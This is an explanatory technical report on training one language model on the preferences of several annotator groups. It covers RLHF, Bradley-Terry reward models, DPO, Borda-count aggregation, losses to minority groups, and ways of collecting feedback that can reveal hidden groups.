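# Training one model on the preferences of several groups: algorithms, results and limits

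## How models are trained on human preferences, and three ways to treat disagreement

A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Developers first train it on a very large collection of text, then train it further so that its answers suit the people who will use it. Much of this further training relies on judgements about which of two answers is better. The usual methods pool these judgements as if one person had made them all. But people, and groups of people, want different things, and research on pluralistic alignment looks for ways to take those differences into account. Most of the training methods from this research modify a standard procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

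### From demonstrations to comparisons

After its first training, a model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights.

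In supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers to sample prompts, and developers train the model to imitate those answers. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with about 40 contractors and about 13,000 prompts.

Good answers are hard to write, though, and qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct example to copy. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. So in the next stage, an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Ouyang and colleagues sped this up by asking annotators to rank four to nine responses at a time, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons per ranking.

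### Turning comparisons into scores

Developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. It is usually a language model whose final layer they have replaced with one that outputs a score. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(\text{gap}), \qquad \text{gap} = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

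Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$ is the chance that an annotator prefers $y_1$. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a 50% chance, which rises to about 73% if $y_1$ scores 1 point higher than $y_2$ and about 88% if it scores 2 points higher.

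Training then looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, by minimising this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of comparisons, $y_w$ is the response that won, $y_l$ is the one that lost, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the set. The loss for a comparison is about 0.31 if the winner scores 1 higher than the loser, and about 1.31 if it scores 1 lower.

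Suppose 100 annotators judge the same pair and 73 of them choose the first response. The average loss is lowest when the gap between the two rewards is about 1. A wider gap would fit the 73 choices better, but it would fit the other 27 worse and raise the average loss. The reward model therefore represents the disagreement as a modest gap, without any record of who disagreed. The gap is the same whether every annotator is unsure or two groups have firm and opposite preferences, which is one reason a single reward can fail.

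The formula uses only the differences between scores, so comparisons determine scores only up to an added constant, which can differ from prompt to prompt. Scores of 5 and 4 predict the same choices as 105 and 104. Score differences are therefore identifiable, meaning that unlimited comparisons would determine them, but the scores themselves are not. This is harmless with a single reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that two rewards differing only by such a constant lead to the same best policy. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that human demonstrations had an average score of zero.

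With several groups, the constant matters if a developer wants to know which group is worse off. That requires comparing the levels of the groups' scores, and preference comparisons alone do not give those scores a common zero point. The constants do not change which policy maximises the sum of two groups' scores, because they add the same amount to every response.

### The penalty for drifting

In the last stage the language model acts as the policy: it writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The objective is

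$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy answers $x$ with $y$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, normally the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. The number $\beta$ sets how much drifting costs.

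*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) was an early paper to apply this penalty to language models. A reward model is reliable only on responses like those in its training data. Without the penalty, the policy can learn to produce strange responses that the reward model scores too highly.

The penalty also decides what happens to disagreement. The best policy under this objective is

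$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

with $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities add to one. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, combined this with the Bradley-Terry model. If a share $p$ of annotators prefers $y$ to the only alternative, the best policy gives $y$ a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,p^{1/\beta}$. They put typical values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the shares to somewhere between the 10th and the 100th power. Take an 80/20 split, $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference policy that gives both answers equal probability. The odds go from 4 to 1 to about a million to 1, and the policy gives the majority answer 99.9999% of the time.

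By the same formula, even a narrow 51/49 majority becomes roughly 60/40 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 98/2 at $\beta = 0.01$. With no penalty, the policy would give only the majority answer, as *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out. The policy preserves the original proportions only at $\beta = 1$, which is at least ten times the usual penalty strength.

At its usual strength, the penalty preserves very little variety, though more than would remain without it. This makes Rafailov and colleagues' claim that the penalty preserves variety compatible with Slocum and colleagues' claim that it causes the loss of variety. Slocum and colleagues propose splitting the penalty into two terms with separate weights, one for staying close to the reference policy and one for keeping the output varied. In theory, the right setting restores exact proportions, but in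 their experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, a setting well short of that gave the best results. They suspect that much of the disagreement in comparison data is random error, which favouring the majority helps to correct.

These formulas describe an ideal end point that real training may not reach, but the measured change is in the same direction. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) compared models' answers to opinion surveys with the public's, using a distance that is zero for a perfect match. For US respondents, the distance for Google's Gemma 7B rose from 0.36 before alignment training to 0.52 after it. The test covers alignment training as a whole, so we can't tell from it how much of the change comes from the penalty.

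### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. The formula for the best policy also works backwards: given the policy, it yields the reward, $r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Putting the difference into the reward-model loss gives

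$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(\log\rho(y_w) - \log\rho(y_l)\big)\Big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The ratio $\rho(y)$ measures how much more likely a response is under the policy than under the reference policy. The other symbols are as before. Training raises this ratio for winning responses relative to losing ones. The policy trains on a fixed set of comparisons, without reinforcement learning.

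DPO still assumes one shared reward and still sharpens preferences. If 73% of annotators prefer one response to another, the score gap between them is about 1. At $\beta = 0.1$, a policy that encodes this gap has to multiply the odds of the preferred response by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so it almost never produces the other response.

Both methods remain in use as part of a longer process. Lambert describes RLHF as one component of post-training, alongside supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. The open models Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 go through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). Of OLMo 3's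 roughly 260,000 comparisons, 125,000 came from a heuristic and another 125,000 from a pipeline with GPT-4.1 as judge. Comparisons like these involve no human annotators, so there are no annotator groups to recover from them. Commercial developers still use some human judgments. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its crowd workers.

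### Groups, hidden groups and individuals

Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT reflected the preferences of annotators who were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. Any two of them agreed about 73% of the time. Most comparisons had a single annotator, so the data could not show where people differed. The team thought it was impossible to satisfy everyone at once, and suggested models that developers could condition on the preferences of certain groups. Conditioning means giving the model an extra input, such as a group label, that changes what it scores or writes.

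In this report, a group is a set of annotators who share a recorded label, such as a country or a political leaning. A hidden group is a set of annotators with similar preferences whose membership no label records, so an algorithm has to infer it from their choices. A hidden group may include people with every label. For example, people who want blunt answers live in all countries. An individual annotator's preferences depend only partly on the groups they belong to.

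Serving groups is a different task from personalising for one user. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines personalisation using a reward $r(x,y,u)$, which depends on the user $u$ as well as the prompt $x$ and response $y$, so each user has a separate best policy. One person rarely gives enough feedback to learn from, so personalisation methods often pool data from similar users, and they then use many of the same techniques as methods for serving groups.

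Predicting one user's taste and representing a population's views are separate goals. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, note that predicting one user's taste accurately does not show that a model covers the views of a population. A model that matches the population well may still give a particular user an unsuitable answer.

### Three targets for a model that faces disagreement

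Sorensen and colleagues defined three targets for what a model should say when people disagree. A question that Wu and Bodhwani use illustrates them: "Should the city expand car-free streets?" Suppose 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions, and 20% want to keep current access.

Under **steerable pluralism**, the model faithfully follows a stated perspective. It might answer that the city should expand car-free streets only where disabled drivers keep their permits and drop-off points if it is told to put access for people with limited mobility first. It might favour broad expansion if told to prioritise air quality. Someone has to decide which perspectives to allow, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad labels encourage stereotypes of the people they describe.

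A model trained for **distributional pluralism** gives each answer as often as the population does. Each reply takes one position. Over 100 separate conversations, about 50 replies favour broad expansion, 30 favour exemptions and 20 favour the current arrangement. This is useful to a researcher who wants to test a survey before running it. It works badly for factual questions because, as Rafailov and colleagues observe, if half of all people believe a misconception, nobody wants a model to assert it in half of its replies. Developers must also specify which population the model should match, and a general-purpose chatbot has no obvious one.

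Under **Overton pluralism**, the model presents the range of reasonable views in a single reply. The name comes from the Overton window, a political science term for the ideas that a public finds acceptable at a given time. Here the model would give all three positions and the reasons for each, including the 20% view that most residents reject. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a sizeable part of the population agrees with it. This threshold is contestable, and setting it carelessly produces false balance.

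One model may not be able to treat disagreement in all three ways. A reply that always lays out three positions doesn't match any resident's own answer, but taking one position leaves out the others. A developer can still combine some of the approaches, for example by steering a model to a country's views and then asking it to match the shares of opinion within that country.

Researchers have studied the Overton target less often than the other two. Wu and Bodhwani sorted 29 studies by target and counted 18 for distributional pluralism, 16 for steerable and 4 for Overton, counting a study more than once if it tested several things. Training for the Overton target is fairly new. An earlier system combined the outputs of several community-specific models, whereas *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to give Overton replies directly.

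### The choices ahead

The data a developer needs depends on the target. Steering requires judgements tied to each perspective, matching shares requires a sample that resembles the population, and covering the range requires a list of views that people actually hold. Training methods also differ in three other choices.

- **What is known about the annotators.** The data may carry group labels, or only an identifier that links each person's comparisons, or nothing at all.
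- **How to represent their differences.** Options include a label as an extra input, a mixture of reward models with weights for each annotator, a position for each person in a shared preference space, and a spread of possible scores for each response in place of a single number.
- **What policy to train.** It can be one compromise for everybody, or one policy that changes its answers with the preferences it receives.

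## When a single reward function is not enough

Methods that keep groups apart need richer data or extra training, so a developer should first check whether a single reward function is enough. Standard training produces one however much the annotators disagree. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) imagine a company that builds a chatbot to help high school students apply to college and trains it on its customers' comparisons. Most customers have high incomes and would rather read about things other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training therefore makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. Most users benefit slightly, but low-income students lose advice they need about how to pay for college.

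### A mixture of Bradley-Terry models is not a Bradley-Terry model

Suppose every annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model, but each group $u$ has its own reward $r_u$. If group $u$ makes a share $w_u$ of the comparisons, the pooled chance that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sum_u w_u\, \sigma\big(r_u(y_1) - r_u(y_2)\big)$$

A single reward fits the pooled data only if one set of scores reproduces the pooled preference probability for every pair. This is a strict condition because, for any three responses, the score gap between the first and third must equal the gap from first to second plus the gap from second to third. The gaps implied by averaged probabilities don't generally add up this way.

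Suppose half the annotators score three responses 4, 2 and 0, and the other half are indifferent. The first half choose response 1 over response 2 about 88% of the time and the indifferent half 50%, which makes 69% overall. The overall figure for response 2 over response 3 is also 69%. A single reward that matches both figures predicts that response 1 will beat response 3 in 83% of comparisons, but the true figure is 74%, so no single set of scores matches all three figures. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove the general point with a similar example in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*.

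Training then finds the closest fit. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that training minimises the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the actual split on each pair and the predicted one, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. If the three pairs above are equally common, the fitted reward predicts 65%, 65% and 78%.

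### The fitted reward ranks responses by Borda count

There is an exact description of the order that this closest fit produces. The Borda count, a voting rule that takes its name from the 18th-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda, scores a response by its chance of beating a randomly drawn alternative:

$$\mathrm{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\big[P(y \succ z)\big]$$

Here $q$ is the distribution from which the developer draws responses for comparison. Siththaranjan and colleagues first showed, for RLHF, that a reward trained on pooled comparisons puts responses in the order of their Borda counts. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. The reward-model loss reaches its minimum when its derivative with respect to each score is zero, and for response $y$ this means

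$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\big[\sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\big[P(y \succ z)\big]$$

The left side is the win rate that the reward predicts for $y$, and the right side is its actual win rate, the Borda count. Training adjusts each score until the two are equal. The left side rises with $r(y)$, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. Ernst Zermelo published this equation in 1929 in a paper on scoring tournaments. Shirali and colleagues show that under DPO, too, the higher a response's Borda count, the more the policy raises its probability relative to the reference policy.

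The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely adjustable score for every response. In a real reward model, all responses share the same parameters, so the model's ranking can differ from the Borda ranking, and not necessarily for the better. Halpern and colleagues describe populations in which every annotator prefers one response to another, but a reward that is linear in fixed features ranks the two in the opposite order.

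Developers can also change the voting rule unintentionally if they reduce several judgements of a pair to a majority vote before training, as many do. According to Halpern and colleagues, the reward then ranks responses by how many head-to-head majority contests they win, a different rule, named after Arthur Copeland. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that annotators can gain from misreporting their preferences, as voters can in an election. For example, an annotator who wants a particular response to win might mark down its closest rival.

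### Why the Borda winner can have the lowest average reward

Shirali and colleagues compare the Borda count with the average reward across annotators, using an example in which three groups of equal size score short, medium and long summaries as follows.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Group B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Group C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
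| Borda count | 0.498 | 0.503 | 0.498 |

The Borda counts here exclude comparisons of a response with itself. Medium has the highest Borda count even though it has the lowest average reward and only group C prefers it, by a small margin.

The logistic function causes the reversal because it compresses large reward gaps. Group A prefers long to medium by 3 points, while groups B and C each prefer medium by 1 point, so long wins on total reward by 3 to 2. The 3-point gap makes group A pick long 95% of the time, 45 percentage points above an even split. The 1-point gap makes groups B and C each pick medium 73% of the time, 23 percentage points above an even split. Together, B and C's margins add up to 46 percentage points, slightly more than group A's 45, so medium wins when the choices are pooled.

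The small difference between 0.503 and 0.498 affects the policy considerably. The fitted reward for medium summaries is only 0.013 above the other two. With a penalty strength of $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference policy that gives each length equal probability, the best policy for this reward writes medium summaries 36% of the time, compared with less than 2% for the best policy under the average reward.

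A single Bradley-Terry model also fits this population perfectly. In the pooled choices, medium beats short and long 50.3% of the time each, and short and long split evenly. One set of scores reproduces all three rates, so a developer who checked only how well the reward model predicts comparisons would find nothing wrong.

With two responses, the Borda count reduces to a vote. Shirali and colleagues give an example in which 90% of annotators slightly prefer the second response, scoring it 1 against 0.5, while the other 10% find it offensive and score it −10 against 0.5. The first response has the higher average reward, 0.5 against −0.1. But the second wins 56% of comparisons, and at $\beta = 0.1$ a policy that starts from equal probabilities would give the second response 92% of the time.

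A better loss function can't fix this if the comparisons are anonymous. The same 56% would appear if every annotator preferred the second response by 0.24 points, and in that population the second response does have the higher average. Shirali and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reliably recover the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons, however many there are. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) constructs two different populations that give the same distribution of answers even when each annotator judges a pair several times, so repeating the question may not be enough either.

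Average reward may not be the right standard. In a Bradley-Terry model, the size of a reward gap reflects how consistently someone chooses, so an annotator who always picks the longer summary gets a large gap whether they care deeply about length or just apply a quick rule. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring responses with broad acceptance over those that divide people, and someone who values compromise might be happy with medium-length summaries. Shirali and colleagues use the average partly because the unknown constants in each group's scores don't affect how it ranks responses, but they call the choice of aggregation a social and policy question. The problem with standard training is that it makes this choice implicitly.

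The Borda winner's average reward can fall only so far below that of the best response. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that annotators choose between two responses with probability $\sigma(k \times \text{gap})$, where the gap is the difference in reward and a larger $k$ means more consistent choices. Under these assumptions, it proves that the best response has at most $k\,\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$ times the average reward of the Borda winner. At $k = 5$, when an annotator with the largest possible gap picks their favourite 99% of the time, this limit is about 5. Halpern and colleagues report that when each annotator makes a single comparison and $k$ is large, no method can guarantee a factor better than about $k/2$. The Borda winner's worst-case guarantee is therefore within roughly a factor of two of the best that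 such data allow.

### Changing the alternatives can change the winner

The Borda count depends on $q$, the distribution of alternatives, so the developer's choice of what to compare can change which response wins. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, two groups of equal size assign rewards to three responses. Group A's rewards are 6, 1 and 4, and group B's are 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average reward, 5, regardless of how the alternatives are sampled.

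The second response also narrowly beats the first head to head, with 50.2% of choices. But the first beats the third 57% of the time and the second beats it only 52% of the time, so comparisons with the third response help the first. When the third response makes up 2% of the sampled alternatives, and the other two are equally common, the second has the highest Borda count. When the third response's share rises to 4%, the first overtakes the second, even though the third is neither group's favourite. Unlimited data would not remove this effect.

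This happens only when no single Bradley-Terry model fits the pooled choices. If one does fit, as with the summaries, it fits every pair at once, so how often each pair appears doesn't matter. Otherwise the closest fit depends on which pairs are common, as Pukdee and colleagues' result implies.

Language models make the problem more likely because they often word the same answer in many ways. Halpern and colleagues point out that each paraphrase counts as another alternative and can shift the rewards of unrelated responses. They describe a correction that gives less weight to responses that have many others similar to them, but someone has to decide how to measure the distance between two responses.

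Shirali and colleagues used surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, to test whether real opinions are divided enough for this to matter. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to seriously consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The researchers split respondents into Republicans (45%), Democrats (48%) and people with neither leaning (7%), and estimated each group's rewards from the share choosing each answer. When all answers were sampled equally, "not too likely" had the highest Borda count, although each group ranked it second or third. "Not at all likely", the Republicans' first choice, had the highest average reward. Moving 20% of the sampling probability from some answers to others was enough to change the Borda winner.

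Among 1,519 questions from 19 surveys, some change in sampling could alter the Borda ranking for 306 (20%) and the top answer for 136. For half of those 306, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough to change the ranking.

These figures are calculated from surveys in which respondents chose one answer from a list and never compared pairs. The calculation also assumes that everyone with the same political leaning has the same reward. And people who say they won't buy an electric car are describing their own plans, not how they would like a chatbot to answer. The surveys do show that real disagreement can be large enough for sampling to matter, but often it isn't. For most questions, the Borda count and the average reward gave the same ranking, probably because the groups answered alike.

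### What a distinctive minority loses

Pooling pulls the reward towards the larger group. If there are two groups, $u$ and $j$, with choice probabilities $p_u$ and $p_j$, the pooled probabilities $p$ satisfy

$$p_u - p = (1 - w_u)(p_u - p_j)$$

A group that makes 20% of the comparisons is therefore four times as far from the pooled preferences as one that makes 80%.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, turn this distance into a lower bound on what a group loses. They compare the policy trained on the pooled reward with the best policy for group $u$ alone, and judge both by the group's own reward minus the usual penalty for drifting. The difference between them satisfies

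$$\text{loss}_u \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda\, c}{64\,\beta^2 B^2}\;\varepsilon^2\,(1 - w_u)^2$$

$\varepsilon$ measures how distinctive group $u$ is. It is the distance between the preferences of group $u$ and those of some other group $j$, minus the largest distance between $j$ and any remaining group. With only two groups, it is the distance between their preferences. The guaranteed loss grows as group $u$ becomes more distinctive and as its share of the data shrinks.

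The published theorem does not square the term $\varepsilon(1-w_u)$, but it should, because its proof substitutes the paper's Lemma 1 into a squared distance. The paper's current version also corrects an error in an earlier proof of that lemma.

The other terms come from the assumptions. The reward must be linear in a fixed set of features whose size is at most $B$, and $\lambda$, the smallest eigenvalue of the feature matrix, must be above zero. Every response must have a probability of at least $c$. The proof also assumes unlimited data and a fitted model that reproduces the pooled preferences exactly, which a single Bradley-Terry model usually can't do. A language model gives any particular long text a tiny probability, so $c$ is tiny too, and the guaranteed loss may be close to zero. The bound can therefore show which groups are at risk, but not how much they will lose.

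Any single policy that serves groups with different ideal policies must also fall short of the ideal for at least one group. Changing the training objective can shift this loss between groups, but only a policy that adapts to the group can remove it.

Chakraborty and colleagues measured the effect by having GPT-4 simulate annotators from two groups. One group wanted answers that an elementary school student could easily understand, and the other wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could follow. The researchers trained one reward model on the combined comparisons and varied the ratio of the groups. Accuracy is the share of test comparisons in which the reward model scored the group's preferred response higher.

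| Majority to minority | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 |

Most of the drop in accuracy for the minority occurs by the time the majority outnumbers them 2:1, when the reward model is already slightly less accurate than chance for them. An overall score can hide this. On a test set with the same 10:1 imbalance as the training data, overall accuracy would be about 0.69, almost the same as for two equal groups.

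The policies trained on these rewards followed the same pattern. At 10:1, the minority's win rate against the original model was 45%, down from 52% with equal groups, so by this measure training had made the model worse for them. GPT-4 judged responses to only 50 prompts, so a 7-point difference could easily be chance. But the minority's win rate also fell below 50% in two other pairs of groups, one divided over length and one over friendliness.

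These groups wanted opposite things, but real groups' preferences usually overlap more. A smaller simulation with GPT-2, an early language model, suggests that a minority's preference can be neglected even when it doesn't conflict with the majority's. 80% of the comparisons favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones, and neither group cared much about the other's criterion. Short, positive reviews would have satisfied both groups, but the trained model wrote long, positive ones.

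### When one reward is good enough

If annotators share a reward function and differ only through error, the Borda count and the reward rank the alternatives in the same order. This holds however the alternatives are sampled, and even if the errors don't follow the logistic curve exactly. Halpern and colleagues note that single-reward methods have worked well on tasks where evaluators largely agree.

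Even when groups really disagree, using a single reward model may do little harm. Shirali and colleagues relabelled about 161,000 comparisons from a public dataset to simulate three groups, one preferring long texts, one short texts and one medium-length ones. A reward model trained on the pooled labels agreed with the groups' average reward on 89.6% of test pairs. A loss function designed for pairs judged by all three groups raised this to 93.9%. A developer might reasonably decide that a gain of about 4 percentage points isn't worth the cost of asking every group about every pair. These figures only measure agreement with the average, so they don't show how each group fared.

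One policy for everyone also makes sense where, as Shirali and colleagues put it, a broadly accepted notion of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. For example, the safe dose of a painkiller doesn't depend on the reader's politics. But training on pooled comparisons won't necessarily produce the right policy. If most annotators believe a misconception, the reward will favour it, and separate rewards for each group won't help. In that case, the developer needs expert annotators or a way to check the facts.

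It is hard to tell whether people disagree because some chose carelessly or because their values differ. Pooled percentages can look the same in both cases, so a developer needs more than anonymous comparisons to distinguish them. Siththaranjan and colleagues treat both as cases of "hidden context", meaning information that affects a choice but that the reward model never receives.

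## Collecting feedback that can reveal different groups

An anonymous comparison records a prompt, two responses and a winner. Collecting more comparisons gives a better estimate of how often each response wins, but doesn't show whether people would make the same choice again, or whether people who agree on one question also agree on the next. An algorithm needs this kind of information to separate groups. Developers can't reconstruct it afterwards, so they have to plan for it when they collect the data.

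### Three explanations for a 50/50 split

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) describes three populations of annotators that would each split evenly between two responses.

| Population | One person, asked twice, gives different answers | Answers "no preference" if allowed to |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a preference, but it changes at random from moment to moment | 50% | 0% |
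| Half always prefer one response and half always prefer the other | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference, and everyone picks at random because they have to | 50% | 100% |

Developers should respond to each population differently. If people's preferences change at random, the developer can average their answers. If the split lasts, the developer has two groups to serve. If people have no preference, the developer should find out why, because they may find the responses equally good, equally bad or too different to compare.

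Asking people the same question twice reveals a lasting split in preferences, but it doesn't distinguish random changes in their answers from forced choices. Letting people abstain or declare a tie identifies the forced choices, but the remaining disagreement could still come from either random changes or a lasting split. A developer needs both methods to tell all three apart.

The table assumes that annotators with no preference are equally likely to choose either response. If they tend to pick whichever response they see first, forced choices also distort the overall result.

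### Measuring persistent disagreement

Asking annotators the same question repeatedly also shows how much of their disagreement persists. Choosing the first response counts as 1 and choosing the second as −1. An annotator's leaning $m$ is the average answer they would give if they faced the same question many times, so someone who picks the first response 90% of the time has a leaning of 0.8. Across annotators, leanings have mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau$. Saravanan and colleagues call $\tau$ persistent disagreement. It is 0 if everyone has the same leaning and reaches its maximum of 1 if half always choose one response and half always choose the other.

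Two answers differ with probability $(1 - \text{average product})/2$. For two different people, the product of the answers averages $\mu^2$. For one person asked twice, it averages $\mu^2 + \tau$. Therefore

$$D_{\text{diff}} = \frac{1-\mu^2}{2}, \qquad D_{\text{same}} = \frac{1-\mu^2-\tau}{2}, \qquad \tau = 2\,(D_{\text{diff}} - D_{\text{same}})$$

where $D_{\text{diff}}$ is how often two people disagree and $D_{\text{same}}$ is how often one person gives two different answers.

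Suppose two people disagree 40% of the time and one person asked twice gives different answers 15% of the time. Persistent disagreement is then 2 × (0.40 − 0.15) = 0.5. These figures would fit a population in which 77% of people favour one response, 23% favour the other, and everyone chooses their favourite about 92% of the time. From the 40% alone, persistent disagreement could be anything from 0 to 0.8. InstructGPT's annotators disagreed with each other about 27% of the time, and from that figure alone, their average persistent disagreement could be anything from 0 to 0.54.

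The formula also holds for averages over many prompts, provided both rates come from the same prompts, so a developer can repeat only a small sample of the questions. A tiny sample would make the estimate too imprecise. Even with 200 repeated answers, a 15% rate has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, which puts persistent disagreement between about 0.4 and 0.6. If annotators remember their first answers and repeat them to be consistent, $D_{\text{same}}$ will be too low and the test will overstate persistent disagreement.

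So far, Saravanan and colleagues have tested their method only on synthetic data generated from its own assumptions. A high value could come from two camps that disagree about everything or from many individuals with unrelated quirks, so it doesn't show that there are groups.

### When pooled comparisons determine the hidden groups

Suppose half of all annotators want blunt answers and half want gentle ones, equally strongly. If $z$ is the score gap between two responses for the first half, it is $-z$ for the second half, and the pooled chance of choosing the first response is

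$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(z) + \tfrac12\,\sigma(-z) = \tfrac12$$

for every pair. The same figures would appear if the population were divided over length instead of bluntness, or if everyone chose at random. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, use this symmetry to prove that one comparison from each person doesn't identify the preferences in a population, even if the number of people is unlimited.

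Exact symmetry is rare, however. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of identifiability. Strict identifiability requires a unique answer for every possible mixture, and mixtures of Bradley-Terry models do not meet this requirement. Generic identifiability allows exceptions if scores drawn at random would have zero probability of producing one. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that a mixture of two Bradley-Terry models is generically identifiable if there are at least five responses and annotators compare every pair.

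Counting equations and unknowns suggests why the number is five. With $n$ responses, each group has $n-1$ free scores, because only differences matter, and the size of the first group is one more unknown, for a total of $2n-1$. The data supply one pooled win rate per pair, or $n(n-1)/2$ in total. Four responses give 6 win rates for 7 unknowns, while five give 10 win rates for 9 unknowns. The count doesn't guarantee a unique solution, so the proof uses algebraic geometry to establish one.

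The theorem assumes that there are exactly two groups and that the developer knows the exact win rates for all ten pairs of responses to a prompt. Chatbot data rarely meet these conditions, since a prompt often has only two to four responses and a single annotator. With finite samples, the developer can only estimate the win rates, and near an exception to the theorem, very different mixtures produce almost the same rates. Much remains unproved for pairwise comparisons from three or more hidden groups.

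### Choices among three or more responses

Richer judgements, such as a choice among three responses, can reveal groups that pairwise comparisons miss. Suppose half of the annotators score a blunt, a neutral and a gentle response 2, 0 and −2, and the other half score them −2, 0 and 2. When annotators compare any two of these responses, their choices still split 50/50. But if each annotator picks the best of the three, with probability proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$ as in the Bradley-Terry model, the blunt and gentle responses each get 44% of the choices and the neutral one gets 12%, whereas each would get 33% if everyone chose at random.

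Chidambaram and colleagues apply a 2012 theorem from econometrics that makes this general. If each person makes one choice from three or more responses, unlimited people determine the whole distribution of preferences, without any assumption about the number of groups. People don't have to rank the responses they reject. The theorem has several conditions:

- Each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the response, such as relevance or style, and only the weights differ between people.
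- The features vary enough across responses to separate their effects.
- Extreme weights are rare enough, which holds for most common distributions.
- The prompts and responses that people see don't depend on their preferences.

The last condition can fail if annotators write their own prompts and different groups ask about different things. Neural reward models don't usually use a short list of known features either, and the theory for them is still unresolved.

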